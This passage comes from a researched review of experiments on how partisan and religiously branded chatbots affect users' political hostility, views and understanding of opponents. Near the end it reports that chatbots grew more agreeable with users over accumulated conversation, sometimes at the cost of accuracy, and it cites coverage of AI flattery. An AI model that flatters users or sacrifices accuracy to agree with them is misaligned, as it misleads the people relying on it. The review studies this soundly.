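The third result is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. The other two held up, but they came about in different ways. An opponent who agreed made people warmer towards the other party, while an ally who disagreed mostly made them cooler towards their own. People's positions on the issue itself hardly changed.

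The agreeing opponent also reduced the distance people saw between the parties on the issue by 9.64 points, or about a fifth. After a month or more, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared, except that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from them on the issue.

The baseline condition, in which a chatbot from the user's own party agrees with him, is the most relevant to branded chatbots because it is roughly what GIPPR offers a conservative. People found this conversation the most satisfying, and it left them with the widest gap in warmth. But every group in the experiment had a conversation, so comparing the conditions doesn't show whether an agreeing ally makes hostility worse or merely fails to reduce it.

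The results also suggest that a branded chatbot could be more useful in discussion if it sometimes disagreed with its own side or agreed with the other. A conservative chatbot that sometimes said "many conservatives disagree with me on this" or "progressives have a point here" would weaken the link between party and opinion. A Catholic chatbot is well placed to do this in America, because Church teaching is closer to the Republican position on abortion and to the Democratic position on the death penalty. However, users enjoy such moments less. Among Republicans, only agreement from an opponent had a statistically significant effect, so a conservative maker couldn't count on disagreement from its own chatbot to do much good.

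### Debating and seeking common ground

How people talk to a chatbot may matter as much as which side it takes. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on a contested issue. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other position, while 58 wrote an essay alone. The chatbot tried to win a debate in some conversations and looked for common ground in others.

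Participants who were defending their own views became less hostile to people who disagreed with them, although the researchers had expected debate to entrench those views. Hostility fell by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a search for common ground, a difference too small to be meaningful. These participants also moved further towards the other side's position than the essay writers did. Hearing a firm opponent seems to have helped, but only when the opponent was a machine.

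Common ground mattered more for people who had to argue against their own view. For them, a cooperative chatbot reduced hostility by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than a combative one did.

People who argued against their own view while a chatbot defended it reported about half a standard deviation less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who wrote essays against their own view alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot support their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. The same could happen to a user who asks a like-minded chatbot for help with an opponent's argument, and that user might understand the argument better by working through it alone in writing. The finding needs to be replicated because the study had so few essay writers.

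The benefits were again short-lived. When 350 of the participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new issue, those who had defended their own views showed no lasting drop in hostility. Those who had argued against themselves scored slightly higher on general perspective-taking, but the researchers hadn't planned that test and say the result needs further study. Feeling warmer towards opponents didn't increase support for democratic norms either. Among people defending their own views, that support fell relative to the essay writers, although many had started at the top of the scale, so their scores couldn't rise.

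### One dominant chatbot or several

Supporters of branded chatbots can point to the danger that people's opinions could become more alike if hundreds of millions of them take moral questions to a few similar chatbots. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots tend to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary model drew people's choices closer together.

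When chatbots bring people's views closer together, the effect is mostly welcome on matters of fact. In tasks with a correct answer, the Conlon and Schwardmann chatbot made people more accurate. In tasks that depended on personal preferences, it made them more confident that they had chosen well, but nobody could check whether they had. A Mennonite who consults a chatbot about military service and comes away closer to the average American view hasn't obviously made progress, and a distinctive position is now less well represented in public debate.

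Several chatbots with different outlooks could preserve more of the variety in people's moral views, but many branded products run on the same few models, so a Catholic chatbot and a general-purpose one may share habits of reasoning that neither group of users chose. A chatbot that keeps Catholics distinct from everyone else may also make them more like one another. Two parishioners who once got different advice from different priests could now get the same advice from an app. Letting each church build its own version, as Gloo plans to do, would preserve more variety within Christianity than a single Christian chatbot would.

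### From a few minutes to months of use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and participants were paid to use a chatbot assigned to them. A conservative who has used GIPPR for a year chose it himself, can stop when he likes, and may trust it as he would a familiar columnist. That trust could make the chatbot's effects larger, but they could also be smaller, because someone who picks a chatbot for its politics may already hold most of the opinions it would give him.

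The fading effects are hard to interpret for the same reason. They show that one conversation does little lasting good, and one conversation with a chatbot that agrees with the user may do little lasting harm, but they don't show what happens when people have these conversations every day. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* notes that Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so the shifts they found may not have lasted a week.

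In a study described by Penn State that was closer to ordinary use, 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers examined how five models behaved as the conversations accumulated. The added context made four of the five more agreeable, sometimes at the risk of accuracy. The study covered explanations of political topics as well as personal advice, but it measured the chatbots' behaviour, not their users' opinions. The results suggest that experiments using chatbots with no conversation history may understate how much chatbots agree with regular users.

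The experiments on party politics also took place only in the United States, where most people side with one of two parties and many know what views to expect from each. Kim and colleagues' method depends on those expectations. In a country with seven parties, a voter may have no clear idea what supporters of the fourth-largest think about taxes, so an unexpected answer would contradict a weaker expectation. Religious identity may work differently, since a Baptist who asks a Muslim chatbot about fasting may know little about the practice without seeing Muslims as opponents. Information might do more for him than for a committed partisan.

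The most serious difficulty is that the gains in warmth came mainly from conversations with the other side's chatbot, while users of branded products have usually sought out their own side's. Most liberals and most conservatives did the same when He and colleagues offered them a choice, and the participants in Lira Luttges and colleagues' first study disliked the prospect of talking even to a chatbot from the other party. The benefits probably depend on someone arranging the conversations, such as a teacher who has a class question both GIPPR and a progressive chatbot, or a parish and a mosque that try each other's chatbots and then discuss the answers in person.

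A longer experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit people who want a particular branded chatbot, give half access now, and make the rest wait six months. Both halves would have chosen the product, so differences between them would come from using it. The researchers could then have each participant discuss a moral question with a real opponent, and ask the opponent afterwards whether the participant had understood the other side's reasons.
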